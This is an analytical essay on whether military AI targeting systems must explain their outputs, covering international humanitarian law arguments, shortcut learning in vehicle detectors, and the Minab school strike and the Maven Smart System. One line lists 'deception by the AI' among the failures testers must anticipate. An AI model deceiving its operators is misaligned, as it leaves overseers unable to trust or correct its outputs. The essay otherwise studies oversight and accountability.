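In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, US Military Academy, June 2026), William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks ten questions about unexplained AI. The second is whether good test results can justify using a system in operations if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. The system might be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic might later produce a disastrously wrong one.

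Suppose a detector has learned to report a tank wherever a vehicle stands among deep ruts. Its test set contains images of 500 tanks, all among ruts, and 500 other vehicles, of which 10 are among ruts. The detector gets 990 of the 1,000 images right and reports 2% of the other vehicles as tanks. A second detector that had learned the shape of a hull and gun could easily get the same score, so a force cannot tell from the score which of the two it has bought. In a muddy farming district where one civilian vehicle in five stands among ruts, the first detector will report 20% of civilian vehicles as tanks, while the second may still report about 2%.

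Real systems do learn such shortcuts. In the radar experiment, Shaya exposed one by blanking out the vehicles, without explaining what the network's parameters were doing. A tester who suspects that a system relies on ruts to identify tanks can similarly test it on photographs of tanks on tarmac and tractors in mud. An overall score is therefore not enough, but it does not follow that only an explanation could reveal what the score misses.

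But the tester has to suspect the ruts first. Boothby writes that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, and must test for all of them. His examples include bias, a misread task, enemy hacking and deception by the AI, and end with "any other cause", which suggests that nobody can complete the list. An explanation that marked the ruts would show testers a weakness they had not thought of, which they could then confirm by experiment. Explanations are therefore most useful before fielding, when there is still time to run the experiment.

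Linked systems make wrong reasons harder to spot. Boothby's third question is about several AI systems that contribute to a combined output. Suppose the detector mislabels the harvester as a tank and passes that label to a second program, which ranks it as the top threat because it is close to a supply road. The ranking makes sense for a tank, so a planner who asks for the reason gets a sensible answer based on a false label. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that an error in one such system can cascade through a whole planning process.

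### Weighing doubt without seeing the grounds

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the same academy, makes a different argument in *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). A commander has to verify a target, and Sullivan doubts that anyone can do that without knowing what information led the system to propose it and how the system weighed that information. He cites a US naval handbook under which combatants should make "an honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, based on all the relevant facts available. A commander given an unexplained output does not know some of the facts on which the decision rests.

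An unexplained output is hard to combine with other reports. If one vehicle in ten in an area is a tank, the odds that any given vehicle is a tank are 1 to 9. A detector that uses video and infrared is ten times as likely to raise an alert for a tank as for anything else, so an alert moves the odds to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. An infrared operator then reports the heat pattern of a heavy engine, which is also ten times as likely to come from a tank as from anything else. If the two reports are independent, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92%. But if the detector raised its alert because of that same heat pattern, the operator's report adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 53%. A commander who does not know what the detector responded to cannot tell which probability is correct.

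The most common safeguard for an unexplained output is to check it against other information. The ICRC's submission says users should cross-check AI outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence, but this works only if the other intelligence is independent. Ordinary documentation can help users find an independent source. For example, a commander who knows that the detector uses infrared can ask for a human observer instead of a second infrared reading. The commander needs an explanation of the particular output only when no independent source is available and they have to know which of the detector's inputs mattered.

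Sullivan thinks proportionality is an even harder problem, because it means weighing civilian harm against a military advantage that changes with the course of the war. He quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If a system weighs the two and gives only its conclusion, the commander may have lost control of the assessment without noticing. This is a strong objection to software that recommends strikes. It is much weaker for a detector that only labels vehicles, because people still do the weighing. Some armed forces already use software to estimate civilian casualties, according to the ICRC's submission, and their commanders treat the estimate as one of several sources of information.

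### Learning from mistakes and assigning responsibility

Boothby accepts that people also make mistakes, and probably make more as the pace of war increases. He suggests the key difference is that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's mistake, but may not find out what went wrong with an AI in time, or at all. If an analyst mistakes a harvester for a tank, a colleague can ask her why, learn that the unloading pipe looked like a gun, and warn the rest of the unit that afternoon. If an AI detector makes the same mistake, the unit does not know whether to distrust it around long pipes, around farm machines or in wheat fields.

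Engineers can still learn from an unexplained error. They can edit the pipe out of the image, or change the background, and see whether the label changes. The ICRC's submission recommends reviews after operations, and suspending a system with reliability problems until developers have modified and re-tested it. Neither step requires explaining the original output. But experiments and re-testing take time, and meanwhile the unit must either do without the detector or risk repeating the mistake.

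Responsibility is a separate worry. Boothby writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the equipment their state issues them is lawful, within any limits set in the weapons review or the instructions for use. The commander relies on the reviewer, who relies on the testers, who have to work closely with the developers. If a strike kills a harvester's crew, the commander, reviewer, testers and developers may all have acted reasonably, and nobody may be able to show which step went wrong.

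Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, explain that whether an attack was lawful depends on whether the commander's assessment was reasonable, which depends largely on what the commander knew or should have known. When information reaches a commander through several layers of software, it becomes harder to reconstruct what was available and what people ignored. They conclude that legal responsibility remains but becomes harder to attribute. An explanation of the model would help only a little, because it would not show what appeared on the commander's screen or what an analyst had said the day before. Boothby and the ICRC's position paper both leave accountability outside their scope.

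### The Red Cross position

The ICRC is strictest about autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Because the user does not choose the particular target, they have to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period of use, would be lawful. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if it prevents the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output.

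The ICRC applies this reasoning at two stages. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore always unlawful, if users cannot direct it at specific military objectives in the normal or expected conditions of use. A weapon that passes this test can still be unlawful to use in a particular place. For example, a commander might activate a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. Anyone who sent an armed version of the harvester detector over farmland where nobody had tested it would lack the same knowledge.

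The phrase "explain its output" overstates what the ICRC wants the user to understand. The user must know how the sensors work, what target profile the weapon looks for, and what effects it is likely to have in the circumstances, including the risk of error and of enemy deception. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where the user has to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser to judge what jamming or smoke would do to it. The user needs to know how that kind of weapon works and fails, but doesn't have to reconstruct the calculations of one particular bomb. The treaty ban the ICRC proposes likewise covers weapons whose *effects* people cannot *sufficiently* understand, predict and explain, and good testing can establish much about a weapon's effects.

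The ICRC is less flexible about complex swarms and weapons that keep learning after activation. People could predict a swarm's behaviour only as a range of probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that such weapons, when based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But people can also predict the errors of an ordinary learned detector only as probabilities, so there has to be a line somewhere between such detectors and swarms. In a March 2019 statement, the ICRC acknowledged that it was "challenging to pinpoint" how much predictability and reliability the law requires and asked states for their views, and its 2026 paper does not give a figure.

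The position paper does not cover decision-support systems, but the 2025 submission does, and its demands are different. In it, the ICRC says that developers *should* make these systems as explainable as possible, so that users can understand how inputs lead to outputs and can challenge the result, and that users *must not* rely on the outputs as the sole basis for a legal assessment. So for a detector that advises a human planner, the ICRC recommends explanation but insists on other evidence. It also accepts that careful use of such tools could reduce harm to civilians.

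### Boothby's thresholds

Boothby asks whether people can really trust what they cannot explain, but he does not argue for prohibition. He suggests that the confidence they need will depend on several things, including how serious a mistake would be and how well the system has performed. He thinks states will probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They would then set a threshold for each use in national policy, and weapons reviewers would apply it to individual systems. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to go to war or to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most uses of force a high or very high score.

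He also expects that a state fighting for its survival will vigorously pursue any technology that promises a significant battlefield advantage, even if some interpretations of the law would forbid it. He offers this as a prediction, not as a legal justification.

The proposal depends on being able to measure trustworthiness, as Boothby recognises. He would have testers assess a system's performance and opacity, but he does not explain how to combine the two. Suppose one detector is right 99% of the time in tests but completely opaque, while another is right 95% of the time and lets testers inspect its reasons. To rank them with a single score, a state would have to decide how many extra errors it would accept in return for being able to see the reasons. The legal scholars Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers address this trade-off in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), a chapter that, according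 to the Asser Institute (2024), offers decision-makers a general guideline derived from existing law.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

None of the articles in the table mentions explaining a machine's output. In an earlier article, *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), Kwik and van Engers conclude that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a *fully* opaque system could be unlawful because people could neither foresee nor explain its behaviour well enough to carry out their duties. They mainly analyse robotic weapons and leave out software that only supports decisions. The ICRC believes its proposals follow from existing rules but concedes that states disagree about what those rules require, which is one reason it wants a new treaty.

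The duties fall on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they need reasonable grounds for their decisions. An explanation of the output can supply some of those grounds, but so can other evidence. Suppose the detector has a strong record in similar terrain, a drone crew can see a turret, and intelligence reports place an armoured unit nearby. The commander then has good grounds to believe the vehicle is a tank, and an explanation of how the detector reached its output would add little. Conversely, an accurate explanation that the detector responded to a long pipe would not establish that the pipe was a gun.

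Sullivan's side has a good reply: the law requires a judgment about the particular object at the time of attack. A test record describes many past cases and cannot show whether a hotel still houses troops, or whether the lorry that carried soldiers yesterday is carrying refugees today. This is a convincing reason not to attack on a test record alone when the target's status depends on how someone is using it. Still, the missing facts can come from outside the model. The objection is strongest when there is no second source and nobody has tested the system in such conditions. The commander then has only the system's label, and Article 57 requires further verification if it is feasible. If it is not, and doubt remains about a person or a normally civilian object, the Protocol's presumption of civilian status rules out the attack.

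Weapons reviewers can more easily demand explanations than a commander in combat, because they have more time. The ICRC says that a reviewer can anticipate how an autonomous weapon will operate only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. Boothby notes that reviewers need to consider only the intended circumstances of use. A reviewer could therefore approve the detector for use in desert but withhold approval for farmland until testers find out what it responds to there.

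### Defence against missiles

Many people who would object to an unexplained strike on a vehicle accept the automatic guns and interceptors that ships and bases already use against incoming missiles. These systems are not legally exempt because they are defensive, since Article 49(1) counts violence against an enemy as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

These arguments are weaker for missile defence. An incoming missile is always a military objective, so a commander does not have to weigh doubts about how it is used. Kwik and van Engers cite missile defence as a case where human decisions are too slow, and a crew with a few seconds to act could not use an explanation anyway. Holding fire is also not the cautious choice, because the missile may then kill the people the system protects. The ICRC itself notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars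 and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that in almost all cases an operator supervises them and can intervene.

A system may still identify a target for the wrong reasons, and how serious that is depends on what else could look like the target. A ballistic missile arriving at 2,000 metres per second is far faster than any civilian aircraft, so a simple speed check that anyone can understand will tell them apart. But many cruise missiles fly at roughly the speed of an airliner, and some attack drones are as slow as a light aircraft. To recognise those, a learned system has to rely on subtler features, and near an airport, relying on the wrong ones could lead it to mistake a civilian aircraft for a weapon.

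The ICRC similarly contrasts two offensive weapons. One that responds to the signature of a particular enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, while one that targets utility trucks converted to carry soldiers could easily hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, and to places without civilians. The second condition is necessary because a tank detector can mistake a harvester for a tank, even though tanks themselves are always military objectives.

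## The case for relying on tested performance

Some people accept these legal duties but deny that the duties require explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that a weapon is safe to use if its users can predict what it will do, and that they can learn to predict this without understanding how it produces its outputs. He assumes that armed forces are trying to obey the law and set their systems to miss some real targets to avoid attacking civilians.

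### Weapons that contain no opaque model

Wood begins with autonomous weapons already in service that select their targets without a learned model. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by their sound, by the vibration of the ground or by radar. The automatic guns that protect ships pick out missiles mainly by speed and heading. Armed forces have used many such weapons for decades and understand why they fire.

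These weapons make mistakes that a trained user can foresee, which Wood calls predictable misbehaviour in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024). An anti-radiation missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, the missile has behaved as expected, and the fault lies with whoever launched it there. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood adds that anti-tank weapons that respond to sound or vibration may attack construction or farm machinery. He does not think this makes the weapons themselves unlawful, because the duties of precaution and proportionality apply to each use.

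A weapon with no AI could also destroy a harvester. But a commander who knows that a munition responds to heavy engines can predict that it will respond to a harvester's. The commander can do this because the rule explains how the weapon works in general. Nobody has such a rule for a learned tank detector. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. The same is true of a defence, and the long record of radar-seeking missiles provides little evidence about image classifiers.

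Wood also discusses systems that do contain opaque models. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in close-range air combat, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects. Their designers almost certainly cannot explain every manoeuvre, but an AI pilot is unlikely to attack a civilian by mistake in a fight between jet fighters. In Wood's view, opacity is a problem only if it affects a choice that could go badly wrong. By that standard, it is a problem for a detector that labels vehicles near a village.

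### Knowing when a system works

Wood uses a UN report's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators can't say in advance what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. The same would be true of a soldier they sent in. Wood concludes that people should ask whether they can predict what a system will do *given* a certain situation. Users need to know when the system works and when it doesn't, and training can teach them this without making them engineers.

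A single test score is not enough for that. *Reliability Standards* gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and most often in a sandy desert. A marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism will get better results than a novice with the same rifle. Reliability depends on the task, the place and the user as well as the weapon, so a laboratory figure can create false confidence. The tank detector therefore needs separate test results for snow, desert and farmland, and its crews need to know those results.

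The score also has to measure the right thing. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) points out that a system might hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. A system that held fire more often would look less reliable at striking but could be the better one to use.

This is the best version of the performance view, because separate results would have exposed the snow errors that an acceptable average hid. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which conditions to test. Soldiers know that sand jams rifles, but testers may not suspect that a detector responds to ruts. Wood accepts that a learned system can behave in new ways when it meets something its training left out. Test results from twelve landscapes may therefore be a poor guide to how the system will perform in a thirteenth.

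Wood relies on limits set beforehand to control weapons that nobody supervises after launch. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) compares such a weapon to an office thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. He still controls the temperature, and he is at fault if a sick colleague visits and the room is too cold. A commander controls a weapon by restricting its targets and the conditions of its use. If a drone can operate only briefly and only over an enemy trench, Wood thinks it needs no more supervision than artillery shells fired at the same trench. But how well such limits work depends on how much the commander knows about what is inside them. They would keep the detector away from farms only if someone knew that farms were a problem.

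Relying on tested performance might exclude many systems based on machine learning. *Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate*, an article that opposes the case for a ban, predicts that many weapon designs of this kind will fail proper reliability tests, and that for a time all of them might. It also predicts that manufacturers and armed forces will respond by pressing for lower requirements.

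### Who benefits from an explanation

Wood agrees that explanations are useful to the people who design and repair a system. They help engineers check that a model responds to the right features, and find the fault when it doesn't. He doubts that explanations help the people who use the system in combat.

If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. A list written beforehand of everything that might affect its choices would be too long to use or would leave things out. If someone supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the model's error, while a full one may require a computer scientist and more time than the crew has. Explanations can also be useless. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which coloured maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in a photograph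 of a dog look much the same.

Wood's more original worry is that good explanations may create unearned confidence. Soldiers trained on one system might think they can operate another because it also explains its outputs. Commanders might assume that anyone who reads the explanations critically can supervise the system. Officials might treat explainability as a "check box" and field a system that nobody knows well. Wood presents no experiments on this, though other researchers have tested how explanations affect operators.

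His historical example is the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died. Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew, their Aegis combat system and other units, and argues that better communication would have prevented the disaster whether or not Aegis was explainable. This is good evidence that explainability is not enough. But Wood also quotes a diagnosis of "overconfidence in the abilities of the system", and Aegis had none of the explanation tools he is worried about, so crews can evidently trust a system too much without them. Better communication would not have helped with the harvester either, because the label itself is wrong and a well-organised team would pass on the same wrong label faster.

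Wood concedes that explanations are useful to engineers for finding faults, and this concession also matters more than he allows. Finding out whether an error will recur is that kind of fault-finding, and a unit may need the answer between missions.

### Handlers and working dogs

Wood proposes relying on familiarity with a system instead of explanations of its outputs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* argues that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as being like the handlers of combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog sometimes does something unwanted. But a handler who has trained with the dog knows when this is likely and keeps the dog on the leash at those times.

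Wood's Labrador, Buddy, illustrates the point in both the 2024 and 2026 articles. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, including one that means Buddy thinks there might be food and one that means he knows there is. The second is faster and more frantic, but this description is little use to a stranger, who doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

Handlers of AI would join the project while developers were still training the model. They would study the data, watch for mistakes and look for inputs that cause more. In the field they would decide whether using the system was lawful, and they would be responsible for the results. Afterwards they would help with repairs and help decide on any retraining. A handler who had watched the tank detector's training would know that the data included no farm machines, and would distrust the detector near wheat fields without needing an explanation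 of any particular output. This is an advantage, although good records of the training data could give other users the same warning.

Wood himself points out where the comparison fails. A dog's mistake usually has a particular cause, such as a fright, and the handler can restrain the dog. A model's mistake often indicates a wider fault, which a network can spread to many machines at once. A detector that mislabels harvesters, for example, will do so in every unit that uses it.

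Buddy's sniffing changes when he finds food, but a detector's "tank, 94%" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Wood also soon finds out whether there was food, while a drone analyst may never learn what the vehicle was. Working with such a system for a long time could therefore make people more confident without making them better at predicting it. Wood partly accepts this. In 2024 he expected a dog's handler to predict its behaviour far better than an animal psychologist could, but in 2026 he adds that familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions and that some technical knowledge is necessary.

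A system's limits may also change after a handler has learned them. Stories of Purpose's *AI in the battlefield* points out that updates, retraining and new conditions can alter performance. In Shaya's radar experiment, adding images of some vehicles made the network worse at recognising others, so a handler who knew the old version would have relied too much on the new one for those other vehicles. Wood proposes involving handlers in retraining. That is feasible if the armed forces train the model themselves, but harder if a company supplies it and the Pentagon wants to field each new version within 30 days.

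Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software instead, so that they can bear to lose the machine.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The idea that results can justify a practice without an explanation is much older than AI. Aristotle observed that people with experience but no theory often do better than people who know only the theory. He also thought that in some subjects it is enough to establish that something is true, without showing why.

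Doctors still use some treatments because evidence shows they work, without fully understanding how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on a plausible explanation, however, has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Similarly, an armed force might kill more civilians if it chose a less accurate detector because people could understand it.

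The comparison supports testing a system for a stated use, as regulators do when they approve a drug for a particular illness. But it is limited because developers may retrain a model every few months, while an approved drug keeps the same composition. Unlike patients, an enemy will also try to make the system fail, for example by disguising its tanks.

An example from medicine shows how a correct prediction can mislead. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients.

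A defender of tested performance can fairly reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the hospital should not use it for anything else. But someone had to notice the odd result for asthma to see the difference between that use and others. Similarly, a system trained on convoy records might rate a dangerous road as safe because convoys there always had a heavy escort.

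Opinion in medicine is divided. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The ICRC is similarly stricter about autonomous weapons than about systems that advise.

### Unexplained human judgement

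People cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. An analyst who says she mistook a harvester for a tank because of its long pipe might similarly be inventing a reason.

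Peters (2022) replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason also commit themselves to acting on it. If a manager rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, colleagues will call her inconsistent. People therefore tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given. When the psychologists showed the same pairs of faces again, participants kept choosing the face they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. A program that explains a model's outputs has no such influence on the model, so if the explanation is wrong, it stays wrong until a programmer corrects it.

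Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent, and he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. His argument gives some support to Boothby's point that people can learn from a human mistake, since an analyst who has blamed the pipe will probably be more careful about long pipes in future. But her explanation does not show that the pipe caused her mistake. The experiment with the faces suggests that giving a reason can change later choices, but it does not suggest that the reason explains the earlier one. An investigator could better find out what misled her by showing her similar pictures with and without the pipe, just as an engineer would test the detector.

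### When there is no time to explain

In missile defence, the time a crew has to consider an explanation depends largely on the missile's speed. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, and the ship needs 20 seconds to launch an interceptor and hit the missile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second will arrive in about 67 seconds, which leaves the crew about 47 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, it will arrive in about 22 seconds, which leaves them about 2 seconds.

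Wood argues that when time is short, a handler's trained instinct is a quicker check than an explanation. That may be right with 47 seconds, but with 2 seconds instinct is probably no use either, and the crew has to decide in advance whether to let the system fire automatically. That decision depends on the system's test record and what else is likely to be in the sky.

But this is an argument only against explanations during the attack. Engineers can still study the system before it goes to sea and after it has fired, as Wood accepts. The argument also doesn't apply to a list of targets that planners prepare the day before a strike, since they have time to ask why the detector classified something as a tank. Lack of time can also result from a choice. Stories of Purpose warns that faster operations leave less time to check information and take precautions. A force that uses AI to propose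 targets faster than its analysts can check them could slow down.

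## The case for tracing the whole decision, and the Minab school strike

The arguments for explanation and for tested performance both focus on the model. A third view is that an armed force should be able to explain the whole path from source data to a person's approval, of which the model is one step. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, an investigation of an American strike on an Iranian school, takes this view and calls on US investigators to examine the intelligence, the targeting decisions and the precautions, and the part AI may have played in "each of these steps".

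An attack can be wrong even when every part of the targeting system works as designed. If a planner asks why a building is on today's target list, a full answer covers who first identified it as military, when and on what evidence, which software put it on the list, and who has checked it since. Only the software part of that answer is a matter for AI engineers, and the rest is ordinary record-keeping. This year's bills in Congress would require some of those records.

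### Stating uncertainties, assumptions and biases

One proposal for making the path visible is to list with every output its uncertainties, assumptions and biases. An uncertainty is a reason the output might be wrong, stated with a number if possible. An assumption is something the system or its users take to be true without checking. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction. The table lists all three for two invented outputs, one from the tank detector and one from a database of buildings.

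| | Detector: "tank, 94%" | Database: "naval facility" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody has tested the detector on farmland, so 94% may not match how often it is right there | The last confirmed observation is ten years old |
| Assumption | The object is a tank, a truck or an artillery piece | The building still has the same use |
| Bias | The detector tends to report long metal objects as tanks | Analysts add military sites more often than they remove old ones |

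Most of this requires no insight into the model's parameters. The uncertainties and assumptions come from test reports, design documents and file dates, which the force should already have. Biases are harder to declare because someone has to find them first. Until someone tests the detector on a harvester, the bias entry in its column will be blank, and people may wrongly take that as reassurance.

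The statement also has to stay with the output as it passes from one program to the next. Suppose a decision depends on four steps, each of which is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the errors are linked, the figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, so a commander who sees only the last program's 95% sees the highest possible figure for the whole decision.

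Too many warnings would defeat the purpose. A list of 1,000 targets with six caveats each has 6,000 in total, and planners will stop reading them if nearly all warn that imagery may be out of date. A caveat is more useful if it has a consequence. For example, if nobody has checked a building in the past year, the software could hold it back until an analyst has looked at a recent picture.

### How the Maven Smart System works

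In the war with Iran, much of the path from data to approval ran through one platform, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it existed. The system is part of Project Maven, a wider programme that also supplies image-detection models. Staff use the system to see the models' results and plan strikes. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir.

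The platform first gathers data, drawing on 179 sources in 2024 at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Staff can ask questions about documents in ordinary English using language models, so far Anthropic's Claude. A former Maven technology chief says the language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

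An error can enter at any of these steps.

| Step | Possible error | Record that would help trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | A database lists a building under its former use | Who last confirmed the entry, when, and from what evidence |
| Image detection | The model labels a harvester "tank" | The original image, model version, settings and score |
| Language model | A summary leaves out the one document that mentions civilians | The question, the documents supplied and the full answer |
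| Strike planning | The program finds the best weapon for a target that is not military | The inputs to the ranking |
| Human approval | Each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked the target | What each reviewer saw and checked, and for how long |

Combining these steps saves much labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but the exercises are mainly evidence of efficiency. People who collect data by hand sometimes notice that two sources disagree. When software collects the data, either the software or someone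 assigned to the task must compare the sources.

### The strike on 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February. A satellite image that Amnesty examined shows the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, in the southern city of Minab, undamaged at 10.23. Iranian officials said the school was hit at 10.45. Staff had started calling parents at about 10 to ask them to collect their children, but many pupils lived in outlying villages and were still at the school when it was hit.

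The weapon was probably a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only US forces were using in this war. The number that struck the school is less certain. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, describes three and says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered pupils after the first. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by 95.5 WSB, listed the number as still unknown in July.

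Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian authorities first gave a total of 156, and the UN mission later reported 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, a total of 182. Iranian officials reported more than 175 children and teachers killed, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). An early official breakdown gave at least 110 schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. Amnesty could not check any of the Iranian figures because it had no access to the site and the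 authorities had shut down the internet.

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), where the attack damaged or destroyed at least 12 structures, the nearest about 74 metres from the school. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor the attack on the compound explained the damage. The missiles therefore appear to have gone where planners sent them, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

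### An old classification and an unseen note

The school building was once part of the compound. Amnesty's satellite image from October 2013 shows it inside the military perimeter. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, it had three gates of its own, and two guard posts were gone. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area. Amnesty could not establish exactly when the building became a school.

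The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with information on foreign targets, still classified the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, CENTCOM officers reportedly used that classification to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images. The school had been online for years, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

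One American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays this from the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

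The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used was seven years old. The imagery's age alone does not explain the mistake, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and gates, which had been there since at least 2016, and probably the paint. The classification was older than the imagery, and nobody used the imagery to correct it, either because nobody looked at it closely or because somebody looked and did not realise what the changes meant.

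American forces have made similar mistakes without Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

### Two accounts of AI's part

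In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. The compound had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. They would have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images only if they noticed something odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had. They said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites already on a list.

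In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes's summary of its report, which cites people involved in an internal Pentagon review, military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of the American reporting from Chinese state television, also lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI as causes.

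In both accounts, the original error was an old human record, but they differ on what happened to that record on its way to a commander. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because its sources were closer to the inquiry and came later, though they were anonymous and may have wanted to spread the blame. If the sources are right, the headline "Humans — not AI" is a false choice, because people made the error and then trusted software to catch it.

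Albergotti also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than people. That may be true of a tool designed to compare classifications with recent images. But a military with one of the world's most advanced AI platforms recommended the school as a target and struck it, so having the capability somewhere in the system did not prevent the error.

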